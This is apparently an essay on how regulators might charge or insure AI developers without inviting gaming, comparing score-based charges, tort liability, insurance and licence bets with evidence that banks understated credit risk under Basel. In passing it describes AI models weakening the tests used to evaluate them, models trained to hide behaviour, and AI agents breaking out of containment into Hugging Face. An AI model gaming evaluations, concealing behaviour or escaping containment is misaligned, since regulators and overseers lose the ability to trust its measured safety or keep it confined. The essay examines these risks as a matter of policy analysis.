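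Their other proof concerns AI agents that use tools such as a web browser or a payment system, and it requires a fifth assumption. Tools can go wrong alone or in combination. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and 100 tools form 4,950. If every tool and every pair needs its own test, a developer that runs five tests per tool covers 50 out of 55 with ten tools but only 500 out of 5,050 with a hundred. Unless spending on tests grows as fast as the square of the number of tools, the covered share shrinks towards zero. Wang and Huang acknowledge that the distortion is smaller when dimensions are related, because work on a tested one can also improve an untested one. One careful habit, such as asking before spending money, might make hundreds of pairs safer.

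They also argue that merging all the tests into one overall score makes the problem worse, because a single number gives feedback in only one direction. This objection would apply to any charge, since a charge must be a single sum of money. But the agent in their main model also maximises one weighted total, and it still has a reason to work on every dimension in that total.

In the case described so far, the model leaves the test alone and shifts its effort towards whatever the test covers. Wang and Huang call this the Goodhart regime. In what they call the Campbell regime, the model puts effort into weakening the test, for example by producing work so complicated that the evaluators miss more of it. They conjecture that models switch to the Campbell regime above some level of capability, and that over some range above that level, a more capable model may leave its designer worse off. They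 acknowledge that they have not proved either claim. Both claims also assume that a test never covers more as the model becomes more capable, and part of the argument for the threshold remains unchecked.

The distinction matters to a regulator even if the conjectures fail. If developers only shift effort towards what the tests cover, the regulator can respond by covering more. But adding tests achieves nothing if developers weaken them as fast as the regulator adds them. Companies can also weaken tests in ways that models can't, by lobbying over which tests count, restricting the testers' access, or hiring the testers. The regulator may not resist very hard. Goodhart observes in *Goodhart's law* that authorities like to show that they have met their targets, and sometimes tolerate manipulation to claim a success. If the charge raised the average score from 70 to 90, the regulator could announce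 a success and would have little reason to ask how developers had done it.

### When the charge would backfire

The charge would reduce safety only if developers could game the test with little effort for the points they gained. This depends mostly on the test, and the argument fails if the easiest way to score well is to make the model safer. But a developer may only need to tune a version of the model for the test, and training against a test could also teach a model to hide a behaviour instead of dropping it.

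The case also depends on gaming and safety work competing with each other. If they did not compete (*θ* = 0), a charge of 1 in the small model would produce 3 units of gaming and still double real effort, which is the earlier argument for a sliding charge. Competition is likely where the same few researchers do both jobs. A company could reduce it by giving the jobs to separate teams, as Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that different teachers could teach basic skills and higher-level thinking, but the teams would still share a budget and computers. Some test preparation may even help, because a team that expects the regulator to look for situations in which its model lies, and so looks for them itself, is doing safety work.

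The third requirement is that the developer's own motives for safety are weak but not absent. A developer that cares nothing about safety has no safety work to cut when the charge arrives. With powerful gaming, the charge reduces real effort from 1 to 0.67 when *v* = 1, leaves it at 2 when *v* = 2, and raises it from 3 to 3.33 when *v* = 3.

Defenders of the charge can reply that developers have stronger motives than this. A company that games its tests risks damage to its reputation, lawsuits after an accident, and the loss of employees who joined because they cared about safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for people who do some good work without a bonus, but Wang and Huang leave reputation to future research. In the small model, these pressures could both raise *v* and penalize gaming. Suppose each unit of gaming earns the developer 3 through a lower charge but brings expected losses of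 2 from these risks. The net gain per unit is then 1, the same as when gaming was feeble, so the developer stops gaming and doubles its real effort.

This reply is more convincing for some harms than for others. Lawsuits add little deterrence against a disaster that would bankrupt the company anyway, and employees who own company stock face the moral hazard that worries Chatwell. Reputation works best on faults that customers notice, such as a model that lies about having finished a task. The buyers whom carmakers fooled probably benefited from the deception, so they had little reason to punish anyone. When the danger is a rare disaster that would mostly harm strangers, customers may not find out that a model is less safe than its score suggests until the disaster happens. The outside pressures that would keep a developer honest are therefore weakest for the harms that most justify a charge.

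## The case for tying money to harm, to a bet or to conduct instead

If developers can easily game a score, a regulator could instead make them pay for the harm their models do, have them stake money on a model before they release it, or penalise them for careless work. Supporters of each approach expect it to be harder to game than a test, although insurers and anyone settling the bets would still look at test results.

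### Liability and compulsory insurance

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants to rely mainly on the courts. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that liability directly addresses the risks that developers create for people who are neither their customers nor their shareholders. A developer that expects to pay for every injury it causes has a reason to prevent injuries whether or not a test covers them, and an inflated safety score would not reduce the damages it owes.

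American law falls short of this. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of Weil's research, explains that victims would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and that declining to build the model does not count as a reasonable precaution. Weil would apply strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm even if it took reasonable care.

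Weil would also make insurance compulsory. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) presents this as an alternative to bills under which developers would choose and pay the private bodies that certify them. An insurer loses money on claims if it charges too little and loses the customer if it charges too much. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $500 million and the true chance of a full claim is 5% a year, so that claims cost it $25 million a year on average. If a gamed score convinces the insurer that the chance is 2%, it might charge $10 million and lose an average of $15 million a year. A regulator that made the same mistake would lose no money. The insurer therefore has a reason to hire its own specialists, repeat the developer's tests and keep watching after the policy starts.

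Insurers have funded safety assessments before. In 1894, fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, because they needed honest assessments of electrical equipment that might burn down the buildings they covered. American car insurers fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

But insurers with their own money at stake have also been badly fooled. Before the 2008 financial crisis, some guaranteed complicated mortgage investments that they could not properly assess. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* notes that these guarantees made the investments more attractive to buyers, and that some of the insurers later needed bailouts. Weil accepts that bearing the risk is not enough to make an insurer a good judge of it, and would add capital requirements for insurers and have developers pay part of each claim.

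An insurer can also reduce claims without reducing harm. Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, broadly favours regulation by insurance. Even so, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites critics who found insurers encouraging customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. Insurers are most tempted to do this where victims must prove negligence, because courts tend to compare the defendant with the rest of its industry. The insurer then wants every customer to meet the industry's standard, but has little interest in research that would raise it. Strict liability removes most of this problem, since the developer must pay for the harm it causes however well it compares with its rivals.

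### Disasters that nobody could pay for

The standard objection to liability is that it can't deter disasters that would bankrupt the developer anyway. Weil takes this seriously in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which says that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible.

Insurance raises the amount a developer can pay in damages, but not by enough. Trout estimates that no company has more than $20 billion of cover. Alphabet or Microsoft could survive a $20 billion judgment without insurance, but many of the start-ups could not, based on figures from mid-2025. All American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of surplus capital, or 7% of the estimated $16 trillion cost of COVID-19. An insurer has little reason to price a disaster accurately if that disaster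 would bankrupt it. Weil concedes that for those risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor.

Weil's main answer is to collect the money earlier, through punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose that each year a careless practice has a 10% chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $16 trillion disaster. Ordinary damages for the smaller accident would cost the developer $10 million a year on average. The disaster would cost the public $160 million a year on average, and the developer would never pay most of it. If a court added $1.6 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened, the developer would pay that average of $160 million a year too.

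However, this creates a new target, because the developer could avoid the whole bill with a narrow fix that prevented the $100 million accident but left the chance of the disaster unchanged. A reader raised a similar worry in a comment on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, and Weil agreed that there was "a potential Goodhart problem", because companies might eliminate the warning shots without doing much about the catastrophe. Weil's remedy is to make punitive damages depend heavily on how much preventing the small accident would also help prevent the large one. A court would have to estimate this for a disaster that had never happened.

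Weil expects the link to be fairly strong in practice. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Weil blames weakened safeguards and failed containment, and argues that the worst scenarios would involve the same failures. If one leading developer causes a catastrophe too costly for any single firm to cover, Weil suggests making every leading developer pay a share of the losses, as American nuclear operators must after an accident at any reactor.

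Rare losses are also hard to price. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a history of accidents. Insurers need only a price at which they are willing to sell coverage, and they can charge more when there is little evidence about the risk, which gives developers a reason to let outsiders examine their systems.

The extra charge would be steep. Cyber insurance typically costs between 0.05% and 0.5% of the maximum payout each year. Insurers told Trout they might sell an AI developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover at 6–10%. Trout expects no ordinary insurer to offer much more than $500 million. Trout would still require the few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover against named catastrophes, and would push them to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as nuclear operators did. At 6–10%, $2 billion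 of cover would cost $120–200 million a year, about what the $20 billion developer would save by qualifying for a lower tier of Chatwell's reserve.

A premium of that size could change a developer's behaviour, but only if it fell when the developer became safer. An insurer that cannot tell a safe developer from a reckless one will charge both a lot. Trout also wants to bar developers from using captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A captive would base its premium on the parent's own view of the risk.

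### What AI insurers sell in 2026

Many ordinary insurers are trying to avoid AI risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to adopt standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quotes a lawyer who has seen a growing number of insurers ask state regulators for permission to use these clauses. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers are among the companies that have sought exclusions, and that regulators approved more than 80% of the requests. By November, exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies, and *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) warned brokers that most of their clients had not checked for them.

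Specialist insurers, by contrast, are offering cover for AI risks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Insurers claimed to cover the threat in 53% of the cases where they had taken a visible position, excluded it in 20% and were unclear in the rest. These figures come from public materials, including marketing, so they probably overstate what insurers would pay. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Armilla offers up to $25 million of liability cover and AIUC up to $50 million, which is less than a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns in a day.

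None of the products covers the losses if one widely used model failed and thousands of insured businesses made claims at once. Insurers rely on most customers not having accidents in the same year. Bolivar, in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, reports a reinsurance broker's concern that existing methods struggle to model such losses.

Test results also matter to these insurers. AIUC ties its cover to an audit, and Weil expects insurers to set premiums partly from capability and safety evaluations. Weil has also proposed that compulsory cover should increase with a model's measured dangerous capabilities, and was still presenting the idea in a talk announced by Harvard College (2026). Under that proposal, a developer could reduce its insurance bill by making its model look less capable, just as it could reduce a score-based charge.

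An insurer has better defences against gaming than a fixed formula does. It can change its tests, demand more evidence or refuse to renew, and if it relies on a gamed score, claims will eventually reveal the mistake. But they will reveal it soon only if the harms are frequent and modest. Trout finds much less need for an insurer to improve safety in those cases, because customers and ordinary lawsuits already push developers to be careful. Trout sees the most to gain in the case of rare catastrophes, but there an insurer could rely on a gamed score for decades without losing money.

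### A licence that works as a bet

Claims arrive too late to correct a mistake about the risk of a rare disaster, so another approach makes the developer risk its own money before release. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a market that developers of bad models would choose not to enter.

A developer pays a fee, *C*, to enter, then picks a licence from a menu that the regulator has published. Each licence sets how much the developer may earn, up to a maximum of *R*, based on the evidence from testing. That evidence depends partly on luck, so a bad model sometimes does well. The developer cares about its average payoff, given how often its model would produce each result.

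The regulator has to write the menu so that no licence pays a non-compliant developer more than *C* on average, but every compliant developer can find at least one that pays them more than *C* on average. Developers know more about their models than the regulator does, and under these conditions they use that knowledge to decide whether to enter.

The simplest licence pays a fixed amount for passing a test and nothing for failing. Suppose a developer pays a fee of 1 to enter and receives 4 if its model passes. The developer of a bad model that passes 20% of the time expects to receive 0.8, which is less than the fee, so it stays out. The developer of a good model that passes 90% of the time expects 3.6 and enters. But if gaming the test raises the bad model's chance of passing to 30%, its developer expects 1.2 and enters too.

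For the $20 billion developer, the payoff could be the $2 billion a year it expects from its next model, which would make the fee $500 million. With a 30% chance of passing, the bad model would earn $600 million on average, which is $100 million more than the fee. Its developer would therefore pay for any gaming that gave the model that chance for less than $100 million.

Entry is worthwhile when the chance of passing exceeds *C*/*R*, here 25%, and the regulator can change that threshold by changing the fee. With a fee of $1.6 billion, a model would need a better than 80% chance. The good model would still come out $200 million ahead on average, but entry would not be worthwhile for the bad model even if gaming raised its chance from 20% to 30% or 70%. Under a sliding charge, every point gained by gaming would save the developer money.

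A high fee would give the good developer a one in ten chance of losing $1.6 billion, and a cautious or small company might not take that risk. Singh and colleagues assume that developers care only about the average outcome, but acknowledge that real ones may be more averse to risk. They also warn that such schemes could raise the cost of entry and strengthen the largest firms.

The bet also works only if the developer doesn't know the result in advance. If it could test ten bad versions of a model on the regulator's actual questions, and each had an independent 20% chance of passing, at least one would pass 89% of the time. The developer could then expect to earn 3.57, almost exactly what the good model earns.

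Singh and colleagues also describe a licence that builds up over many questions. The developer's stake starts at *C*, and each result multiplies it by

1 + *λ*(*h* − *τ*)

where *h* is the score on that question, *τ* is the required average and *λ* is how boldly the developer chooses to bet. With *τ* at 0.7 and *λ* at 1, a correct answer multiplies the stake by 1.3 and a wrong one by 0.3. A model that is right 70% of the time breaks even on average. One that is right 90% of the time gains 20% per question, and its average stake after ten questions is about six times the fee, if the cap allows it. At 60% accuracy, the average stake shrinks to about a third of the fee.

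Researchers tested a related licence on software that sorts photographs of birds into land birds and waterbirds. In the training photographs, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water, so a model could do well by looking at the background. A model trained to resist this shortcut reached the cap of 250, while one that often relied on the background never recovered its fee of 15. The difference came from difficult pictures, such as waterbirds on land. The regulator had to know about the shortcut beforehand to set up that test, and a regulator of AI developers may not know which shortcuts to look for.

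### Why a checklist usually fails

The main theorem of Singh and colleagues identifies the safety requirements that such a market can enforce. The regulator can write a menu that keeps out every non-compliant developer and attracts every compliant one only when the evidence distributions that count as non-compliant form a closed, convex set. Whenever they do, such a menu exists. (An evidence distribution is a list of the possible test results with their probabilities.)

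"Convex" means that mixing two non-compliant models at random always produces another non-compliant model. Most checklists don't meet this condition. Suppose a regulator requires more than 70% on an honesty test and more than 70% on a test of refusing dangerous requests. Model A scores 95% for honesty and 50% for refusals, and model B scores the reverse, so both fail. If the developer tosses a coin to decide which model answers each question, the combined system will score 72.5% on both tests and pass.

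To see why no licence can deal with this, take one that pays according to a single question drawn at random from the two tests. The average payoff to the coin-tossing developer lies exactly halfway between the other two:

*E*<sub>mix</sub>[*π*] = ½*E*<sub>A</sub>[*π*] + ½*E*<sub>B</sub>[*π*]

Here *π* is the payoff and *E* its average. If neither A nor B can expect more than the fee, the mixture can't either. So the regulator must either shut out the mixture, which meets its requirement, or offer a licence from which A or B could also profit. With a long series of questions, it could measure both scores and admit the mixture as compliant, but it would then have licensed a service in which every answer comes from a model it had rejected.

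The less important condition, "closed", means that a model exactly on the line must count as failing. No licence has an expected payout above its fee for a model that scores 69.9% or 69.99%. The expected payout at exactly 70% is practically the same, so it can't exceed the fee either.

The regulator could respond by treating every mixture of bad models as bad. But a model with scores of 100% and 70% fails the checklist, as does one with 70% and 100%, and an equal mixture of the two scores 85% on both. The regulator would therefore have to refuse a developer whose single, sound model scored 80% on both. Alternatively, it could require a minimum weighted average of the two scores, which satisfies the theorem. That would let a very honest model make up for helping people with weapons. (Oddly, the market could enforce a rule that a model must pass at least one of the tests, since mixing models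 that fail both never produces a pass.)

This result is awkward for safety regulation, because a good score in one area rarely makes up for a disaster in another. The theorem also doesn't address the gaming that most worries critics of a score-based charge. It defines a compliant model by its evidence, so a dangerous model that has learned to produce good evidence counts as compliant. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that developers can overfit a benchmark while the model keeps a harmful capability, and that a badly chosen requirement could make weak standards look legitimate. Their framework does let evidence accumulate after release through continuous monitoring, and a developer would find it harder to prepare a model for months of real use than for one test.

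### Regulating how the developer works

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover companies that spend heavily on AI research, say more than $1 billion a year, and should focus on what those companies do more than on their models. They do not choose among the possible rules, which range from disclosure, through risk protocols and a chief risk officer who reports to the board, to constant inspection of the kind nuclear plants face.

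They compare AI developers to banks. A failure in a bank's processes can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight, whereas a drug already on the market does not usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does later. An AI developer might let a rival state steal a secret algorithm, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems. No test of a model would reveal either. The Hugging Face break-in is another example, because OpenAI's containment of its agents failed during a test.

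They argue that if discovering a dangerous property brought a developer under regulation, developers would have "quite perverse incentives" to avoid investigating and disclosing such properties. They are discussing which companies the law should cover, but a charge that rose with bad results would have the same effect. Developers would save money by not looking for danger, and for now the public depends on them to look. A rule that required developers to look, but didn't charge them more for what they found, would avoid this.

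Companies might try to escape the rules by splitting their spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that with so few leading developers the trick would be obvious. They accept that their approach may not be enough if dangerous models from smaller companies spread widely, and admit they have no very good answer to that problem. Weil names Ramakrishnan among three writers who see liability as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives, a view Weil rejects.

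A developer can sometimes stage good conduct more easily than a good score. It can appoint a chief risk officer whom everyone ignores, or hold a release meeting whose outcome the chief executive has already decided. The minutes will look the same as those of a meeting that made a real decision. Marilyn Strathern's complaint about university audits applies here too.

Other procedures are much harder to fake. If a developer says that its test agents cannot reach the internet, an inspector can try to connect from inside the test environment. If it says that only 20 people can copy its most capable model, the inspector can examine the access logs and try to steal the model. Faking these safeguards all year would involve many employees, any of whom might report it, whereas a small team can tune a model for a test in private. Rules about conduct are therefore hardest to game when an inspector can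 test the safeguards directly.

A developer can also follow every procedure sincerely and still release a dangerous model, because nobody yet knows which procedures are enough. Someone still has to test the model to find out whether it is dangerous. If the regulator graded each developer's conduct and based a charge on the grade, developers would have a new score to game. Fines for specific breaches avoid that problem, but they give a developer that already complies no reason to do better.

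## Did banks understate credit risk because it saved them capital?

Economists have compared the risk estimates that set banks' capital requirements with how the loans performed, and with other banks' estimates for the same borrowers. Most studies that tested whether banks reported less risk where a low estimate saved them capital found that they did. The reason is harder to establish, because a bank may understate risk by mistake if its model is poor, or may have a good model that correctly shows less risk than the old rules assumed.

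### From an estimate of default to a capital requirement

To estimate a company's probability of default, a bank usually starts with the company's accounts. It builds a model of how past defaults were related to figures such as debt, profit and sales growth, and applies the model to its current borrowers. It can also consider things that are harder to measure, such as the quality of management. Loan officers may overrule the model, but if they do so too often, the supervisor can ask the bank to revise it.

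The bank then enters the estimate into what *Bank internal ratings* calls the "supervisory formula". For a loan to a large company, the capital needed per dollar lent is

*K* = *L* × [*N*((*G*(*p*) + √*R* × *G*(0.999)) / √(1 − *R*)) − *p*] × *A*

Here *p* is the probability of default and *L* is the share of the loan the bank loses if the borrower defaults. *N* is the cumulative normal distribution and *G* is its inverse. *R* reflects how closely borrowers' fortunes follow the economy, and *A* adjusts for the length of the loan.

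The earlier $1 million loan has a 1% probability of default, a 45% loss on default and two and a half years to run. The term beginning with *N* gives the share of such borrowers that would default in a year so bad it should come only once in a thousand years. That share is 14%, so the bank would lose 45% of 14%, or 6.3% of the money it lent. The formula subtracts the 0.45% the bank should expect to lose in an average year, which leaves 5.9%. The adjustment for the loan's length raises this to 7.4%, or $74,000. Dividing 7.4% by the basic minimum of 8% gives the risk weight of 92%.

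In the simpler "foundation" version of this approach, the bank estimates only *p*, and the regulator supplies standard values for the rest. In the "advanced" version, the bank also estimates *L* and how much the borrower will owe when it defaults.

Required capital rises steeply with the estimated probability of default, *p*, for the safest borrowers and more slowly for risky ones. Cutting the estimate from 0.2% to 0.1% saves the bank about $11,400 of capital on a $1 million loan, while cutting it from 2.1% to 2.0% saves about $1,300. The first cut is also harder to detect. Among 500 borrowers, a supervisor would expect one default a year if the true probability were 0.2%, and one every two years if it were 0.1%.

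### One firm, two estimates

Germany introduced internal models for credit risk in 2007, but banks could not move all their loans to the new approach at once. Each bank gave its supervisor a plan that divided its loans into portfolios, and the supervisor had to approve the models for each portfolio before the bank could use them to calculate that portfolio's capital requirement. This could take up to five years. Meanwhile, the bank also had to report default estimates for the portfolios still awaiting approval, but those estimates did not affect its capital requirements.

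Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) used this overlap in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. A firm might borrow from two banks, only one of which had moved its loan to the new approach. Both banks had to estimate the firm's probability of default, but only the bank that had moved its loan could save capital by estimating low.

The data came from the German central bank's credit register, which records loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 adopted internal models. The table compares the two kinds of loan at those 45 banks from 2008 to 2012.

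| Average | Estimate did not set capital | Estimate set capital |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of default | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Borrowers that defaulted within a year | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Risk weight implied by the estimates | 59% | 49% |
| Interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

The loans with the lower risk estimates defaulted more often. Differences between borrowers might explain this, so Behn and colleagues compared estimates for the same firm in the same year. Estimates used to set capital requirements were 22–29% lower than those that weren't. The 22% figure also accounts for differences between banks in each year.

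At the median estimate of 0.38%, a gap of that size means that the true probability was about 0.49–0.54%. The bank needed capital equal to 5.19% of the unsecured part of the loan, when it should have needed 5.85–6.09%. On €10 million of unsecured lending, that is €519,000 instead of €585,000–609,000, so correcting the estimate would have raised the requirement by 12.5–17.5%. (Basel II added 6% to the result of the formula, which is why these percentages are slightly higher than the dollar examples would suggest.)

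The effect on the banks' total capital was much larger, because their estimates were furthest from actual default rates for the loans they rated safest. Behn and colleagues sorted the loans into four equal groups by reported probability of default and calculated how much capital each group would have needed if the banks had used actual default rates.

| Reported probability of default | Actual defaults compared with reported | Capital per €100 unsecured, as reported | Capital per €100 using actual defaults | Extra capital needed |
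|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.12% | Almost 10 times | €1.9 | €6.1 | €24.4 billion |
| 0.12–0.39% | 4.5 times | €3.9 | €7.8 | €5.7 billion |
| 0.39–1.14% | 2.7 times | €6.7 | €9.4 | €3.4 billion |
| Above 1.14% | 1.2 times | €13.5 | €14.3 | €1.2 billion |

In total, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion, 76% more than the €45.6 billion that their own estimates implied.

Part of this pattern would appear even if every bank were honest. Sorting loans by their estimates puts those with accidentally low estimates in the top row, just as keeping the best-scoring of ten versions of a model partly selects for luck. But accidental errors alone would make the estimates in the bottom row too high, and those were also too low. The 76% is a rough figure, so I would put more weight on the comparison of estimates for the same firm.

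The lower requirements also helped large banks grow. After the reform, banks that adopted internal models increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that did not, and the increase was largest for firms with low estimated risk. Regulators had wanted banks to favour safer borrowers, but these were the firms whose risk the banks understated most.

### What the banks charged for the risk

Researchers can check how risky the banks themselves believed their loans were by looking at the interest rates they charged. Supervisors did not see the rates on individual loans, so a bank had no regulatory reason to distort them. The credit register did not record them either, so Behn and colleagues worked them out from repayment patterns and the interest payments in firms' accounts.

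In the same year, the same firm paid about 1 to 2 percentage points more for loans whose risk estimates set the bank's capital requirement than for loans whose estimates did not. A bank that truly believed the firm was a quarter less likely to default than another bank thought should have been willing to lend to it more cheaply. The higher rates therefore suggest that the banks did not regard those loans as especially safe.

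The evidence that anyone knowingly reported a false number is weaker. The comparison within firms uses only 1,677 observations, and a lender may charge a firm more because the firm has few alternatives, regardless of its risk. Behn and colleagues considered whether these loans cost more because they tended to default together in bad years. That explanation is unlikely, because they found that the loans defaulted more often in both the downturn and the recovery.

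Losses follow the same pattern as interest rates. Initial write-offs were similar for both kinds of loan, but banks often recognise losses late. After later corrections, losses were 0.64–0.78 percentage points higher in the portfolios where banks' own risk estimates determined their capital requirements.

### The understatement came with new loans

A bank that wanted to falsify its risk estimates could have lowered them as soon as they began to determine its capital requirement. Behn and colleagues checked the estimates for borrowers a bank already had when it moved their portfolio to the new approach, and found no significant fall. With the fullest set of controls, a fall of up to about 5% is within the margin of error.

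The results were different for new lending. Among loans under the new approach, the team compared those made in the 12 months after the reform with those made in the 12 months before. By 2009, estimates understated actual default rates by about 0.8 percentage points more for the newer loans than for the older ones, and by 2010 the difference was about 1 percentage point. Among loans whose estimates did not determine capital requirements, the team found no significant difference between old and new.

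A supervisor would probably notice if estimates for hundreds of existing borrowers fell at once, but a new borrower has no earlier estimate from that bank for comparison. Bank staff could also lower an estimate without changing the approved model, by leaving out bad news that doesn't appear in the borrower's accounts. Suppose a loan officer hears a rumour that a firm may soon lose its largest customer. Recording it would help the bank judge the loan, but after the reform it would also increase the capital the bank needed.

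Behn and colleagues compare banks' understatement of credit risk to Goodhart's law and say they are not suggesting outright fraud. The models worked reasonably well on loans that banks made before the estimates affected capital requirements, but less well once banks had a reason to want low estimates. For the same reason, the researchers doubt that the problem would disappear if supervisors supplied the models, although they had no such case to test.

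A regulator might look for gaming by checking whether the scores of existing AI models jump when a charge begins. The equivalent check on German banks would have found almost nothing. The regulator also couldn't run this check on a developer's next model because, like a bank's new borrower, it has no earlier score.

### Banks that were short of capital reported less risk

If saving capital was the motive, banks with the most to gain should have understated risk the most. Among German loans whose risk estimates determined capital requirements, each extra percentage point in a bank's capital ratio was associated with an estimate about 2% higher for the same firm in the same year. Estimates were not too low in the quarter of loans from the best-capitalised banks. Banks that depended more on lending for their income also reported lower risk.

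American data show a similar link. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, studied syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to the same borrower. Their estimates of the borrower's probability of default should be close, but banks with less capital reported lower estimates. The working paper, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), covered 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. Across a portfolio, the gap in estimates between a bank with little capital and one with plenty could reach one percentage point. That could improve the capital ratio of a typical loan portfolio by as much as a third, for example from 9% to 12%.

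Cautious banks may both hold more capital and rate borrowers as riskier, so Plosser and Santos also looked at changes within each bank over time. The link between capital and risk estimates remained. It was stronger for large loans and for privately owned borrowers, which outsiders know less about. Estimates from banks with little capital also explained less of the variation in interest rates on their loans, which suggests that those estimates reflected less of what the banks knew.

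The American result is harder to interpret because some of the banks were still in a trial period, when they had to report estimates but the old rules still set their capital. These banks had nothing to gain immediately from low estimates, though they might have reported them to prepare for when the estimates would set their capital.

The German and American studies also disagree about which borrowers' risk banks understated most. It was the safest borrowers in Germany and the riskier ones in the United States. Both teams explain their result by the concave formula. Behn and colleagues point out that a small cut in estimated risk saves the most capital on a safe loan, while Plosser and Santos point out that a bank must cut a risky borrower's estimate by more to save the same amount. Since the formula can explain either pattern, neither is strong evidence that banks understated risk to save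 capital. The link between understated risk and scarce capital is better evidence, because it appears in both countries.

*The manipulation of basel risk-weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2014) looked at whole banks instead of individual loans. It tracked risk-weighted assets as a share of total assets at 115 banks, in 21 countries, that eventually received permission to use internal models. In the 2013 working paper, the share averaged 51.5% and fell by 2.9 percentage points after approval. For the average bank, that raised the capital ratio from 10.57% to 11.21% without any new capital.

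The fall was concentrated among weakly capitalised banks. It was also larger in countries where the supervisor oversaw many banks with internal models, and smaller where external auditors had stronger duties. Among banks that later failed or needed a rescue, those without internal models reported rising risk beforehand, as they should have. Reported risk did not rise at those with internal models, and it fell at the ones that were also short of capital.

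### Could the banks have been honest?

Reported risk could fall without manipulation, since a better model would correctly show that some loans needed less capital than Basel I required. Regulators also meant the new approach to require slightly less capital, to compensate banks for the cost of adopting it. In the German data, loans still under the standardised approach had an average risk weight of 61.6%, and accurate use of the new formula would have produced about 59%. This intended discount of 2.6 points is close to the average fall that Mariathasan and Merrouche measured, although they compared risk-weighted assets with total assets and not just with loans. The average fall is therefore weak evidence about manipulation, and the differences between strong and weak banks are better evidence.

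Banks may also have moved into safer assets, which would legitimately lower their risk weights. Mariathasan and Merrouche tried to rule this out by controlling for each bank's loan types, but so few banks published the details that only 148 yearly observations remained, and the overall effect was no longer statistically significant. It became significant again when they dropped the year controls, and it persisted among weakly capitalised banks, but the sample is too small to settle whether safer assets explain the lower risk weights.

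*Do European banks manipulate risk weights?* (2018) deals with this problem better. It uses data on 121 euro-area banks from a review by European authorities, covers only their loans, and accounts for how many had defaulted. Banks that relied more on internal models still had lower risk weights. The difference was greatest for loans in a bank's home country and for loans to companies and households, where the bank knows much more than its supervisor. However, the data cover a single year, so the analysis cannot follow a bank as it switches from one approach to the other.

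The order in which banks moved their portfolios could have distorted the German results, but several facts count against this. Banks wanted to save capital quickly and might have started with the models that gave the lowest risk estimates. But they needed several years of data and the supervisor's approval, could not pick out individual loans, and had to move nearly everything in the end. The models they moved first were also better than the others at telling which borrowers would default. And moving optimistic models first wouldn't easily explain why the problem was worse for loans made after the reform.

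The severe recession in the years after 2007 does not by itself explain why banks underestimated defaults on loans where their estimates affected capital. A model built on data from better times would make that forecasting mistake, but the same 45 banks, in the same years, slightly overestimated defaults on loans where their estimates had no effect on capital.

Scarce data can explain why a mistake lasted, but not why it favoured the bank. In the group of German loans that banks rated safest, the banks' average estimate of the default rate was 0.06%, and the actual rate was 0.53%. Even at the actual rate, a bank with 200 such borrowers would have about a one in three chance of seeing no default in a given year. Its supervisor, who examined one model at a time, would see no more defaults than the bank did. The bank could therefore defend an estimate that was too low for years, whether or not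 it believed the estimate.

Competition between honest banks could produce the same bias. Suppose three banks estimate a firm's probability of default at 0.4%, 0.5% and 0.6%, and the truth is 0.5%. The bank with the lowest estimate needs the least capital, so it can offer the cheapest loan and win the business. The register then records only the 0.4% estimate. This effect, known as a winner's curse, fits the finding that the bias appeared in new loans. It fits the interest rates less well, because a bank that won business by underestimating risk should have charged less than its rivals. Behn and colleagues accept that it may explain part of their result.

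Rigid rules are a less convincing explanation for the low risk estimates. If banks had underestimated risk because supervisors would not let them adjust their models, their estimates should have been more accurate under the advanced approach, which gave them more freedom. In Germany, loans under the advanced approach tended to have lower risk weights than loans under the foundation approach, but higher losses and interest rates. Mariathasan and Merrouche found no clear difference between the two approaches in their international sample.

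Banks can also disagree about risk for reasons other than saving capital. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) compared nine large American banks' estimates for the same syndicated loans. The banks often disagreed about a borrower's probability of default, but only a few were consistently higher or lower than the median bank. They disagreed more systematically about how much they would lose after a default. For an identical portfolio, the bank with the highest loss estimates would have needed twice as much capital as the bank with the lowest. Firestone and Rezende argue that behaviour within the rules can explain at least part of this. For example, one bank may have better lawyers for recovering bad debts, or different records of past losses.

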